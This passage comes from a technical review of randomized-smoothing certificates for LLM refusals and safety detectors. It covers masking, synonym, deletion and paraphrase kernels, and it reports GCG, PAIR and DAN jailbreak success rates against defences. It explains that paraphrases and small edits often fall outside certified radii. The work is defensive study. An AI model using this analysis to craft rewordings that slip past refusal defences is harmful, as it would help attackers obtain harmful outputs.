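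Chen and colleagues recast the search for the worst base model as a fractional knapsack problem, which also works for text. Each possible altered text is an item. Its weight is the probability that the original prompt produces it, and its value is the probability that the reworded prompt does. The worst base model refuses a selection of items whose weights add up to p_A and whose total value is as small as possible. Taking items in increasing order of value-to-weight ratio until their weights add up to p_A gives this selection. The last item may be taken in part, which corresponds to a model that refuses that text only some of the time. The total value is the guaranteed minimum refusal probability for the reworded prompt.

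A small example illustrates the gain. The vocabulary has five words, and the kernel keeps a word with probability 0.6 or replaces it with each of the other four with probability 0.1. An attacker changes one word, and p_A is 0.95.

| Word in the altered copy | Weight (original prompt) | Value (reworded prompt) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original word | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| One of the three uninvolved words | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
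| The attacker's word | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

The worst model refuses all copies in the top two rows, which uses up 0.9 of the weight and adds 0.4 to the value. The remaining 0.05 of weight has to come from the bottom row, where the ratio is 6, so it adds another 0.3. The refusal probability for the reworded prompt is therefore at least 0.7, and the certificate holds. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the simpler inequality would guarantee only 0.45.

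For masking, the knapsack gives the same bound as total variation. The ratio is 0 if any changed token is visible and 1 if the mask hides them all. The worst model therefore assigns its refusals to the zero-ratio copies first, and its refusal probability drops by exactly 1 − β^d. It resembles a keyword filter that refuses when it finds one of the original words and lets the replacement through.

### Random replacement and "black-box tight"

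The five-word example uses the uniform kernel, which replaces a token with another from the whole vocabulary instead of masking it. Any prompt can produce any text this way, so a refusal probability of 1 for one prompt would imply the same for every other. Under masking, it guarantees a refusal probability of only β^d for a prompt that differs in d tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that for the same p_A, threshold and β, the uniform kernel's radius is at least as large as the masking kernel's, provided β is at most 1 − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size.

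In practice, random replacement has almost no advantage over masking, because the advantage depends on replacement occasionally producing the attacker's own word, and real vocabularies are so large that this rarely happens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, Chen and colleagues calculated the same radius for both kernels in 11 of 12 settings. In the other setting, where p_A was 0.93754 and the kernels altered a quarter of the tokens, random replacement just reached a radius of two tokens and masking fell just short.

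Chen and colleagues describe their bound as black-box tight, which means that nobody can prove a better one from p_A alone. The knapsack solution is itself a possible base model, with the measured refusal rate on the original prompt and exactly the guaranteed rate on the reworded one, so any stronger guarantee would be false for that model. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for Gaussian noise, showing that for any change longer than R, some base model fits the votes and yet the answer changes. Tightness does not determine how a real chat model behaves outside the certified radius. The worst-case model is usually an odd one, and a real model may keep refusing well beyond that radius.

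To certify more, a developer needs additional facts about the base model, such as that it always gives the same decision on the same text. Partial items are then impossible, and the problem becomes a 0-1 knapsack. If the prompt in the five-word example is a single word, whole items can add up to at least 0.95 only if the model refuses all five words, so the guarantee rises from 0.7 to 1. But real prompts have so many possible texts that this calculation is intractable without further structure, and the certificates of Chen and colleagues all use the fractional version. They also suggest measuring the refusal rate on several reference prompts at once, which would rule out many of the odd worst cases but lose the simple sorting rule.

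### Certified safety detectors

Chen and colleagues applied the method to safety detectors, using 50 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench. Each base detector was a chat model instructed to label a request as safe or unsafe, and to choose "safe" when in doubt. The kernels altered 10% of the tokens, a diffusion language model repaired the text, and the detector labelled the result. They drew one million copies of each request and computed p_A separately for each request at 99% confidence. The radii below are in token substitutions, averaged over the 50 requests.

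| Base detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

All four are older models. The certificates cover their decisions as detectors, not their answers to users, and don't cover inserted or deleted tokens.

These results depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a request if more than 0.0046% of its altered copies, or 46 in a million, look unsafe. At a threshold of 1%, the average radius over three of the detectors falls from 1.64 to 0.89 for masking and from 1.63 to 0.79 for random replacement. At 10%, it is zero for both. For masking, the zero follows from the formula. With 10% of tokens masked, β^1 is 0.1, so after one change the guaranteed share of unsafe-looking copies is at most 10%, which does not exceed the threshold.

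Masking more tokens would not rescue the majority rule. Chen and colleagues define the critical tokens of a request as a smallest set whose removal leaves nothing unsafe. If there are c of them, the kernel hides them all with probability β^c. A detector that flags a copy only when there is some evidence of harm can then reach at most p_A = 1 − β^c. Substituting this into the masking bound gives

g(x′) ≥ β^d − β^c

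as the best possible guarantee. For one changed token and three critical ones, this difference never exceeds 0.385, whatever the value of β. It can pass one half only if the request has at least five critical tokens. By the annotations of Chen and colleagues, the AdvBench requests have 3.12 on average, so for a typical request no amount of masking can certify even one substitution by majority vote, unless the detector also flags text without evidence of harm.

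With a threshold close to zero, the same formula allows a radius of up to c − 1. The certificate should not extend further, since c changes could make the request harmless. This ceiling averages 2.12 in the annotations, so the 2.02 for GPT-4o is close to the most that a correct detector could have. However, Chen and colleagues did the annotation themselves and did not get a second opinion.

Because the threshold is so low, a harmless prompt passes only if it looks unsafe in fewer than 46 of a million damaged copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from the benchmark MT-Bench, and they caution that this doesn't estimate how often the detector would wrongly flag harmless prompts in general. The method also takes too much computation for a product to use on each message, since concluding with 99% confidence that a prompt is below the threshold would require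 about 100,000 copies without a single flag.

### The padded-suffix setting

Chen and colleagues report larger average radii for Llama-3-8B, 6.41 with random replacement and 6.57 with masking, in a different setting. Many attacks leave the request unchanged and add text after it. To model this, the wrapper keeps the first ten tokens of the request intact, appends 20 repetitions of a padding string, and alters a quarter of all the tokens after the first ten. The radius counts substitutions within that altered region, so it doesn't guarantee stability when an attacker appends any six tokens.

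The masking result is close to the largest radius this setting permits. Masking a quarter of the tokens can't certify more than seven substitutions, however clear the request is, because 0.25^8 is below the threshold of 0.000046. When Chen and colleagues repeated each AdvBench request five times to simulate long prompts, the estimated number of changes that would leave the request harmful rose from 2.12 to 14.60, but the masking radius reached only 6.84. They attribute the gap to applying noise equally to tokens that matter and tokens that don't.

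Altering more tokens raises the radius, to 12.35 when the kernel masks half of them and to infinity when it masks them all. The infinite radius is useless, because the decision then depends only on the first ten tokens. As Chen and colleagues point out, a short addition can change what someone is asking for. A request that begins "How do I open a front door without a key" would get the same decision whether it continued "if I live there" or "while the owner is asleep".

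### Why an attack can't replace the certificate

Four deterministic defences preserved between 82% and 100% of refusals on Llama-3-8B when attackers had prepared their prompts without access to the defence. The defences were a filter for improbable text, example refusals in the prompt, a reminder to behave safely, and a trained protective text. A strengthened attack with full access to the defended system reduced refusals to zero for all four, so the high figures mostly reflected the earlier attackers' lack of knowledge about the defence.

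A certificate doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. But the certificates for whole requests cover only two substitutions, and the strengthened attack adds 20 tokens, so the certified radii don't prove that the randomized defences withstand it.

### How many samples a certificate takes

Certification by smoothing traditionally uses 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per input. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and Chen and colleagues' certification experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 processors. Certification takes this long because p_A approaches 1 slowly as votes are added. Even if the base classifier never errs, certifying a radius of 4σ under Gaussian noise takes on the order of 100,000 votes.

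Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with minimal loss. They approximate the share of the ideal radius that n samples preserve as

1 − 1.64 z/√n,

where z depends on the error rate and is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. The formula assumes that p_A lies mostly above 0.7 across inputs. They tested it on LLaVA 1.6, a model that reads images and text, by adding noise to the image while leaving a harmful text prompt unchanged. With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60% of what 1,000 samples gave and half of what 10,000 gave. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000, on four A100 processors. Calling the loss minimal is generous when half the radius is gone, but 100 samples are plainly enough to find out whether a prompt is worth certifying at all. The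 experiment did not alter any text, and Seferis and colleagues regard the choice of a suitable noise distribution for prompts as an open problem.

For word changes, the number of samples needed depends mostly on the threshold and the kernel. With 90% masking and a majority rule, 100 unanimous votes at α = 0.001 certify five tokens, and 1,000 or more certify six. The setting of Chen and colleagues requires far more votes. With 10% masking, their threshold and 99% confidence, certifying two tokens takes about 460 unanimous votes, three takes 4,800 and four takes 85,000. When they recalculated the average masking radius for real detectors, cutting the sample from a million to 100,000 left it at 1.64, and cutting it to 10,000 lowered it to 1.39.

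A developer does this computation once for each certified prompt, but the deployed system has to repeat the vote on every message. For that, Cohen and colleagues use a procedure that takes less computation. It returns a label only if that label wins clearly, and otherwise abstains. With 100 copies per image, it took 0.15 seconds and abstained 12% of the time. They warn that an attacker inside the certified radius can still bring the vote close to a tie and force abstentions.

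Near-ties matter a great deal for refusals. The certificate concerns the exact probability g(x′), but a running system estimates it from a finite vote. In the example with six changed tokens, the guaranteed refusal probability is 0.525. If the system takes 100 votes and follows the bare majority, an attacker who reaches that worst case gets an answer nearly three times in ten, and can resend the prompt after a refusal. The developer can demand a larger margin when certifying, which shrinks the radius, or treat every unclear vote as a refusal, which increases over-refusal.

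## Certificates for word changes, and why most paraphrases fall outside them

The certificates of Chen and colleagues allow any token to be replaced with any other, but for whole requests they covered only about two replacements. Some other researchers allow only synonym replacements, while others also allow words to be inserted, deleted and reordered. Whether a certificate covers an ordinary paraphrase depends on which of these changes it allows and how many.

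### Listed synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies text classifiers against an attacker who may replace any or all of the words in a text, but only with synonyms from a fixed list. Its smoothing kernel replaces each word with a random member of that word's perturbation set, which contains similar words and the word itself.

Suppose every set has ten members, and the sets for "open" and "unlock" share eight of them. A prompt with "open" and the same prompt with "unlock" then produce the same altered copies 80% of the time, so replacing one word with the other can change the vote by at most 0.2. If the attacker replaces R words with this much overlap, the copies match only when the kernel picks a shared word at all R positions. The largest possible loss is therefore

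1 − 0.8^R.

This is the total variation inequality from the previous section, with the overlap between word sets in place of the masking probability. The loss is at most 0.36 for two replacements, 0.49 for three and 0.59 for four. A thousand unanimous refusals give a lower bound of 0.993, which would certify three replacements but not four. Real words differ in overlap, so Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker picks the words with the least overlap. They also prove that the bound is tight.

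Ye and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, and certified 87.35% of the IMDB film reviews they tested, with every word open to replacement. They did so even though the arithmetic above suggests that long texts would fail. By that arithmetic, a review with 100 replaceable words would fail even if each word shared 99 of its 100 set members with every synonym, because 0.99^100 is only 0.37. Without smoothing, a BERT classifier labelled 91% of reviews correctly, but only 20.1% when an attack program chose the synonyms.

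The way they build the sets explains this. They treat two words as synonyms if the cosine between their embeddings is at least 0.8, then link words through chains of synonyms. When a linked group has fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the whole group as its perturbation set. Two synonyms in the group therefore have identical sets, and swapping them causes no loss. Most replaceable words in the certified reviews must have sets that overlap completely or almost completely with those of their synonyms, because otherwise the losses would have added up and prevented certification.

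However, the smoothed classifier can't tell the members of such a group apart. This does little harm when deciding whether a review is favourable, but for refusals it brings back the problem of small changes in meaning adding up. If the list linked "borrow" to "take" and "take" to "steal", the smoothed system would have to give the same decision on borrowing a neighbour's car and stealing it.

Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the maximum set size for a smaller classifier. With 20 words per set, it labelled 88.5% of reviews correctly and they could certify 65.6%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000 words, accuracy fell to 67.5%, but they could certify nearly all the correct labels. On Amazon product reviews, the method certified only 24.9%, although the earlier methods they compared it with certified 14.0% or less.

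SAFER still comes closest to a true certificate for preserved meaning. Its rewording set contains only sentences made by replacing words with listed synonyms, and any number of words may change. For the ten-word sentence with five forms of each word, a single vote could certify all 9,765,625 versions. The set also excludes prompts that differ by one word but mean something else, as long as the synonym list excludes that word.

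But the guarantee depends on the quality of the synonym list, which may not account for context. The certificate does not cover attacks that use synonyms missing from the list, which Ye and colleagues leave to future work. It also assumes that the sentence keeps its length and word order, so it does not cover even a paraphrase that only moves a clause to the front.

### Moving, adding and removing words

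Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend certification to four operations, with a different kernel for each.

| Operation | What the kernel does | What the certified radius counts |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces words, favouring the closest synonyms | Places moved down the synonym lists, summed over all words |
| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | Positions moved, summed over all words |
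| Insertion | Shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the word embeddings | Positions moved, and distance in embedding space |
| Deletion | Shuffles the whole text and blanks words at random | Positions moved, and number of words deleted |

The synonym kernel addresses a weakness of SAFER, which draws "admirable" as a replacement for "good" as often as the closer "excellent". In Text-CRS, the probability of a synonym falls exponentially with its place on the list, at a rate ε. With p_A as the lower bound for the winning label and p_B as the upper bound for the runner-up, the certified radius is the larger of

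ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε) and −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε.

At the highest noise level in the experiments, ε is 0.02. A thousand unanimous votes would then give a radius of about 214, enough to move each of the eleven words in "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" 19 places down its list. However, a kernel that noisy replaces a typical word with one about 50 places down, which would leave few requests recognisable.

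Shuffling the whole text has a more basic drawback, because any two orderings of the same words produce the same altered copies. "How do I poison rats without hurting dogs?" and "How do I poison dogs without hurting rats?" contain the same words, so a system that fully shuffles its input must refuse both or answer both. The insertion and deletion kernels also have this problem.

The experiments didn't expose it because they used news topics and review sentiment, which hardly depend on word order. On IMDB reviews with BERT, certified accuracy under full shuffling was 91.8%, as high as the ordinary classifier's plain accuracy. The best certified accuracies averaged 90.2% across all operations, datasets and models. That average doesn't require any particular radius, and accuracy falls as the required radius grows, eventually reaching zero. On texts from five attack programs that had fooled an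 unprotected classifier, certified accuracy averaged 81.7%.

Zhang and colleagues exclude paraphrases of whole sentences because, they argue, it is hard to preserve meaning when rewriting this way. Their own results suggest that it is also hard when changing words. They asked ChatGPT whether successful attack texts, all of which had passed an automatic similarity filter, were still similar in meaning to the originals. ChatGPT judged only 73% of them similar. For reordered texts, it judged between 53% and 63% similar, depending on the dataset.

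Deleting words at random is a simpler way to cover added and removed words. If the kernel deletes words without leaving a mark, prompts of different lengths can produce the same copy. Masking can't do this because mask symbols preserve the length of the text, so a copy of a twelve-word prompt never matches a copy of an eleven-word prompt.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) proves that deletion alone is enough to certify against any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements. The proof uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both prompts in the same order. If the kernel deletes all the other words from each prompt, nothing is left to distinguish the two. The bound is then the same as for masking, except that the number of edits of any kind replaces the number of changed tokens. A kernel that deletes 90% of words therefore certifies six edits from 1,000 unanimous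 votes.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the "words" are the bytes of a program file. They report a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 byte edits, using on the order of 1,000 queries per file. Checking every version of a file within that radius would have taken more than 10^308 queries.

A chat prompt is too short to match that radius. Certifying 128 edits under a majority rule requires a deletion rate of at least 99.46%. At that rate, a million-byte program keeps about 5,400 bytes, but an eleven-word question loses all its words in about 94% of copies.

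*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, since longer texts usually remain classifiable after heavier deletion. This complicates the proof because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate, so the original and altered texts no longer go through the same kernel. The bound depends on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest shared sequence, and another knapsack calculation finds the worst base model. The certifier can then check each combination of insertion, deletion and replacement counts instead of each altered text.

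On four language classification tasks, the median number of texts covered by a certificate was up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than with earlier methods. That amounts to about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of a few hundred, each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million. Five more edits would matter a great deal for a request, but requests are often short, and short texts tolerate the least deletion.

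Huang and colleagues also criticise certificates that measure change in embedding space, as Text-CRS does for insertions. They write that such certificates typically don't cover edit-distance changes of any size. A bound on how far the embeddings move doesn't guarantee robustness to the insertion of any particular word.

### Filling the gaps

The self-denoising method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues has a language model fill in masked words. An attacker may replace up to a fixed share of the words with any others, not only with synonyms from a list. This covers synonyms that a list would miss, but it also includes replacements that change the meaning.

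Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to keep the altered copies closer to the original. They have a language model select the most informative words of a text, then mask some of these words, fill the gaps with synonyms from a dictionary, and group the copies by embedding. Only copies in the largest group count toward the vote. The table gives average certified radii in words, measured on GPT-3.5.

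| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT certifies a label when its lead, p_A − p_B, exceeds 2γΔ, where Δ is the probability that at least one changed word stays visible. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how often a visible change alters the label. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary masking bound, and a smaller γ gives a larger radius. Wang and colleagues set γ to approximately p_A, assuming that the label doesn't depend on whether the changed words are visible. An attacker would look for words that violate this assumption. If p_A is 0.9 and Δ is 0.42, the worst case under this assumption is 0.52 and the certificate passes, but the guaranteed minimum is only 0.48.

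The steps around the vote raise further doubts. The proof requires masking to make the two texts identical, but the kernel fills each mask with a synonym of the hidden word. If it masks "process" in one text and "person" in the other, it may fill them with "operation" and "human", so the copies still differ. Discarding all but the largest group can also magnify a difference between two votes, because the same shift is a larger share of the remaining copies. The radius also applies to the shortened text, not the original. Changing one word of the original could lead the language model to select different words, turning one edit into several in the shortened text. The reported radii are best read as estimates of stability, not as guarantees for the prompt a user types.

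Counting changed words gives every replacement the same weight. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) limits both how many tokens change and how far they move in embedding space. A small limit on distance could allow "automobile" for "car" but exclude "person" for "process". The method is meant for jailbreaks of generative models, and its kernel combines random selection of tokens with Gaussian noise on their embeddings. To cover text that an attacker appends, it pads the prompt with dummy tokens and treats the appended text as replacing them, which keeps the total length fixed.

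Embedding distance is an unreliable measure of meaning, though. Ye and colleagues adjusted the word embeddings to move antonyms apart before building their synonym list. Attackers also type words, not embeddings. If a paraphrase changes the sentence structure, most positions will contain a word unrelated to the one originally there.

Prompts that include pictures need a joint certificate for text and picture. Suppose a safety filter flags 90% of the altered copies of a message, and a permitted change to either the text or the picture can lower that fraction by at most 0.3. Each change alone leaves at least 0.6, but the two together can reduce it by 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, leaving 0.39. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that separate certificates for text and images don't combine in general,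 and derive a joint bound. They test it on a safety filter, using memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but not together. Like Chen and colleagues, they set the threshold for "unsafe" well below one half.

SAFER, Text-CRS, self-denoising, AdaptDel and CluCERT have no certified results on refusals. Their tasks are mostly sentiment and topic classification, so their figures are a poor guide to results on refusals. The average IMDB review in the Text-CRS experiments has 215 words, many of which indicate the same opinion, whereas the harmful requests that Chen and colleagues annotated depend on about three words each.

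### How many edits a paraphrase takes

Whether an edit-counting certificate covers a paraphrase depends on how many insertions, deletions and replacements separate it from the original question. The table starts from "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" and counts edits in whole words, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. The third column gives the deletion rate RS-Del would need to cover that many edits with a majority rule and 1,000 unanimous refusals.

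| Paraphrase | Edits | Deletion rate needed | Copies with no words left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Without a key, how do I open my neighbour's front door?" | 6 | 89.3% | 29% |
| "How can I get through my neighbour's front door if I have no key?" | 7 | 90.8% | 35% |
| "What's the trick to getting into the house next door if nobody has given you a key?" | 14 | 95.3% | 59% |

The first paraphrase only moves three words to the front, but this is well beyond the two substitutions that Chen and colleagues certified for harmful requests. The difference is even larger for a masking certificate, which compares the prompts position by position, because all eleven positions now hold a different word.

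The deletion rates in the table are possible in principle, but at 95.3%, copies contain about half a word on average. As with heavy masking, a base model that refuses such copies will also refuse harmless questions of the same length.

A longer prompt leaves more words after deletion, but its paraphrases usually need more edits too. If someone rewrites a 100-word request and keeps half the words in order, the result is at least 50 edits from the original. A majority rule would need a deletion rate of about 98.7% to cover that distance, leaving one or two words per copy.

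### One word apart

Edit certificates also cover prompts they shouldn't. "How do I kill a process?" is about stopping a computer program, and "How do I kill a person?" differs by one word. A chat model should answer the first and refuse the second. A system that does so can't have a certificate of radius 1 for either question, as with the questions about the neighbour's front door and one's own.

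The same reasoning limits pairs that are further apart. If two prompts need different decisions and are D word replacements apart, their certified radii can add up to at most D − 1. Otherwise, some prompt would fall within both radii and have to receive both decisions. For example, two such prompts three replacements apart could each have a radius of 1, but if one had a radius of 2, the other would have a radius of 0.

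A kernel strong enough to certify several edits also makes the two "kill" questions hard to separate. With 90% of words hidden, their refusal rates can differ by at most ten percentage points. At best, the base model might refuse 55% of the copies of the "person" question and 45% of the copies of the "process" question. An exact majority rule would decide both correctly, but a vote over 100 copies of either question would fail to produce the right majority about one time in six.

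The question about opening one's own front door is one edit away from the question about the neighbour's door, while the simplest paraphrase in the table is six edits away, so any edit radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the homeowner's question. SAFER can exclude the homeowner's question because "own" and "neighbour's" needn't be on the same synonym list, but it covers none of the three paraphrases.

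### Certified Semantic Smoothing

One masking certificate addresses refusals directly, and its reported radii are much larger than those of the others. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, from February 2026, calls its method Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method keeps the system prompt and formatting intact, selects a random subset of the user's tokens, and blocks attention to the user's other tokens. The hidden tokens keep their positions, so the input has no unfamiliar mask symbols or gaps in the position numbering. The base model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuned on partly hidden prompts so that it learns to judge a request from fragments.

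The test results look strong. When the method kept 70% of the user's tokens, it cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to optimise its wording, from 84.2% to 1.2%. It cut the success rates of two other attacks from 68.9% to 0.8% and from 72.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%, compared with 96.5% without the defence and 74.3% with a defence that alters random characters.

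It is unclear what the 94.1% measures. The paper defines benign accuracy as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but another table gives an MMLU score of 67.9% for the same setting. Keeping fewer tokens made the attacks even less successful, but keeping only 30% lowered the benign accuracy in the main table to 68.2%.

The certificate has a more serious problem. Let Z be the number of changed tokens that remain visible in a copy, so that P(Z=0) is the probability that the kernel hides all of them. The theorem certifies a decision if

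p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P(Z=0).

The proof derives a different condition. A change can lower the winning label's share by at most 1 − P(Z=0), and it can raise the other label's share by the same amount. The winner is therefore safe only if

p_A − p_B > 2 − 2P(Z=0).

The proof reaches this inequality, but its stated result is the weaker one. A later proposition uses the correct version, but the algorithm that computes the radii uses the weaker one. SAFER's condition agrees with the correct version, since it requires the lead to exceed twice the largest loss.

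For example, suppose a request has ten tokens, the kernel keeps five, and the attacker changes one. The changed token is hidden in half of the copies, so P(Z=0) = 0.5. If the base model refuses 60% of the copies of the original request, the lead is 0.2, and the decision passes because the printed condition only requires a lead above 0. But that 60% could come from refusing every copy that shows the original token and a fifth of the copies that hide it. If the model then answers every copy that shows the attacker's token, the refusal rate drops to 10%, and the supposedly certified system answers the harmful request.

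With only two labels, the printed condition reduces to p_A > 1 − P(Z=0). This guarantees that some copies of the altered prompt will still get a refusal, but not necessarily most of them. Under the correct condition and a majority rule, the largest possible radii are far below the reported ones, even if every vote is a refusal.

| User's tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the correct condition allows |
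|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

At the recommended setting of 70%, the method can't certify even one changed token. The printed condition also doesn't fully explain the reported figures. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, it allows at most seven changes at that setting, but the paper reports a median of eight in one table and an average of 14.6 against GCG in another.

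The guarantee is also narrower than the stated threat model, which includes inserted and deleted tokens. The proof compares two prompts of equal length position by position, so it covers only replacements. The low attack success rates don't depend on the theorem, so they are still evidence that the defence stopped the tested attacks.

Lowering the refusal threshold could recover a valid certificate from the same votes, as in Chen and colleagues' detectors. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens and every copy draws a refusal, the guaranteed refusal rate is at most 30% after one change, 9% after two and 0.24% after five. To certify five changes, the system would have to refuse whenever about one copy in 400 drew a refusal, and a threshold that low would cause over-refusal.

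## Smoothing with paraphrases instead of random noise

Certificates for word changes don't cover most paraphrases, because a paraphrase can change nearly every word of a prompt. A kernel that rewrites the whole prompt might do better. Suppose a language model paraphrases "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" many times, and does the same for "How can I get through my neighbour's front door if I have no key?" The two sets of paraphrases may be very similar, although the questions are seven edits apart. The paraphrases would also be full sentences, so the base model wouldn't have to judge a request from one or two surviving words.

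### SemanticSmooth

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, built a smoothed system of this kind and named it SemanticSmooth. It has seven ways of altering a prompt: correcting the spelling and grammar, putting the verbs in the past tense, replacing verbs and nouns with similar words, translating the prompt (into French), summarising it, paraphrasing it, and reformatting it as markdown. The chat model does the rewriting itself, and random sampling makes each attempt come out differently. The system handles a prompt in five steps:

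1. A small network, the policy, reads the prompt and gives each of the seven transformations a probability.
2. For each copy, the wrapper draws a transformation from those probabilities and has the chat model apply it.
3. The chat model answers every transformed copy.
4. GPT-3.5-turbo acts as the judge and labels each answer as refusal or compliance. The majority decides.
5. The system returns one answer, chosen at random from the winning side.

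The policy consists of a pretrained sentence encoder with one trainable layer on top. Training rewards the policy when the language model refuses a transformed jailbreak or correctly answers a transformed harmless prompt. In their 2024 preprint, Ji and colleagues report that the trained policy tended to select summarising and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spell-checking and tense changes for harmless prompts. The policy therefore alters suspicious prompts more heavily than ordinary ones.

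The table shows results, in percent, before and after adding the defence. For the attacks, lower is better. Ji and colleagues prepared the automatic attacks against the undefended model and then tried the same prompts on the defended one.

| Measure | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: optimised nonsense suffix (GCG) | 97.3 → 4.0 | 91.3 → 1.3 | 53.3 → 4.0 |
| Attack: readable prompts from a second model (PAIR) | 93.7 → 22.0 | 83.3 → 27.3 | 76.0 → 6.7 |
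| Attack: random search (PromptRS) | 94.7 → 28.7 | 63.3 → 2.0 | 85.3 → 5.3 |
| Attack: hand-written (StrongREJECT) | 36.7 → 8.0 | 12.6 → 1.3 | 10.7 → 3.3 |
| Attack: hand-written (DAN) | 42.7 → 10.0 | 15.3 → 2.7 | 15.3 → 7.3 |
| Utility: following instructions | 46.8 → 44.2 | 44.7 → 31.1 | 64.3 → 59.4 |
| Utility: answers preferred to a reference (AlpacaEval) | 86.9 → 84.4 | 90.4 → 81.9 | 94.8 → 87.3 |
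| Utility: science questions (OpenBookQA) | 76.4 → 74.8 | 69.0 → 61.2 | 86.4 → 82.5 |
| Utility: everyday physical reasoning (PiQA) | 68.4 → 67.4 | 54.2 → 50.4 | 81.2 → 78.5 |

All three models are old, but the drop in attack success is large, and Vicuna loses little utility. Much of the protection seems to come from discarding parts of the prompt rather than from rewording it. On Vicuna, summarising alone cut PAIR's success rate to 26.7%, while paraphrasing alone left it at 44.0% and barely changed the StrongREJECT figure (33.3%). A summary can remove the story around a jailbreak, but a plainly worded harmful question has no such story. The tests used jailbreaks rather than simple paraphrases, so they don't measure how stable refusals are under ordinary rewording.

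Ji and colleagues also ran two of the attacks directly against the defended system. PAIR then succeeded 36.0% of the time on Vicuna, up from 22.0%. On Llama-2, it succeeded only 2.7% of the time, far below the 27.3% for prompts prepared without the defence. An attacker with access to the defended system could reuse those prompts, so 2.7% understates the risk. The direct attack was also weak in that experiment, succeeding only 19.3% of the time even against the undefended Llama-2.

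Ji and colleagues report how often particular attacks succeeded against SemanticSmooth. They give no theorem or certified radius, and they don't claim the method has a certificate.

### The missing bound

The total variation inequality holds for any kernel, including a language model that paraphrases. Suppose that, for every pair of prompts in the rewording set, the two paraphrase distributions were at most 0.2 apart in total variation. If p_A were 0.95 for one prompt, the refusal probability would be at least 0.75 for all the others. A developer can calculate this distance by counting when the kernel uses masking or listed synonyms, but not when it is a language model, because the probability of each paraphrase then depends on the whole network.

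The distance can still be estimated for a single pair, x and x′. The developer draws paraphrases z of x, computes how probable the rewriter was to produce each of them from either prompt, and averages

max(0, 1 − P(z | x′) / P(z | x)).

The expected value of this quantity is the total variation distance. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so with 1,000 draws the probability that the true distance exceeds the average by more than 0.06 is at most 0.001. But computing the average requires x′ and access to the rewriter's token probabilities, and a developer who has x′ can test the smoothed system on it directly. A certificate is useful for wordings that nobody has written down, and estimates for individual pairs don't cover those, however many are computed.

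One experiment suggests that the distances may not be small. Ji and colleagues took pairs of GCG prompts that made the same harmful request with different nonsense suffixes, and had Vicuna rewrite both. They showed people the two rewritten prompts and the model's answer to one of the originals, and asked which prompt the answer belonged to. People chose correctly 74% of the time for paraphrases, 68% for summaries and 62% for spell-checked versions. If both originals produced the same distribution of paraphrases, nobody could do better than 50% on average, and the excess over 50% can't be larger than the total variation distance. If each rewritten prompt was one random draw, 74% accuracy implies an average distance of at least 0.24. The study used only about 100 prompts, so the true figure could be lower.

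The learned policy adds to the problem because it may apply different mixtures of transformations to two wordings of a request. The total distance is at most the distance between the two mixtures plus the average distance between the outputs of each transformation. If the policy summarises one wording 80% of the time and another 30% of the time, the distance between the mixtures is at least 0.5, and this bound cannot certify a majority.

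Privacy research does offer a bound that covers every pair of prompts. Some researchers use paraphrasing to hide who wrote a text, and they want the output to reveal little about the input. Differential privacy makes this precise by requiring that no output be more than e^ε times as probable from one input as from another. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that sampling from a language model meets this condition if the scores it gives to possible next tokens stay within fixed limits. For a paraphrase of n tokens at temperature T, with scores cut off at b_min and b_max, *DP-GTR* (2025) gives

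ε = 2n(b_max − b_min) / T.

Under this condition, rewording a prompt can multiply the probability of compliance by at most e^ε, so

g(x′) ≥ 1 − e^ε (1 − p_A).

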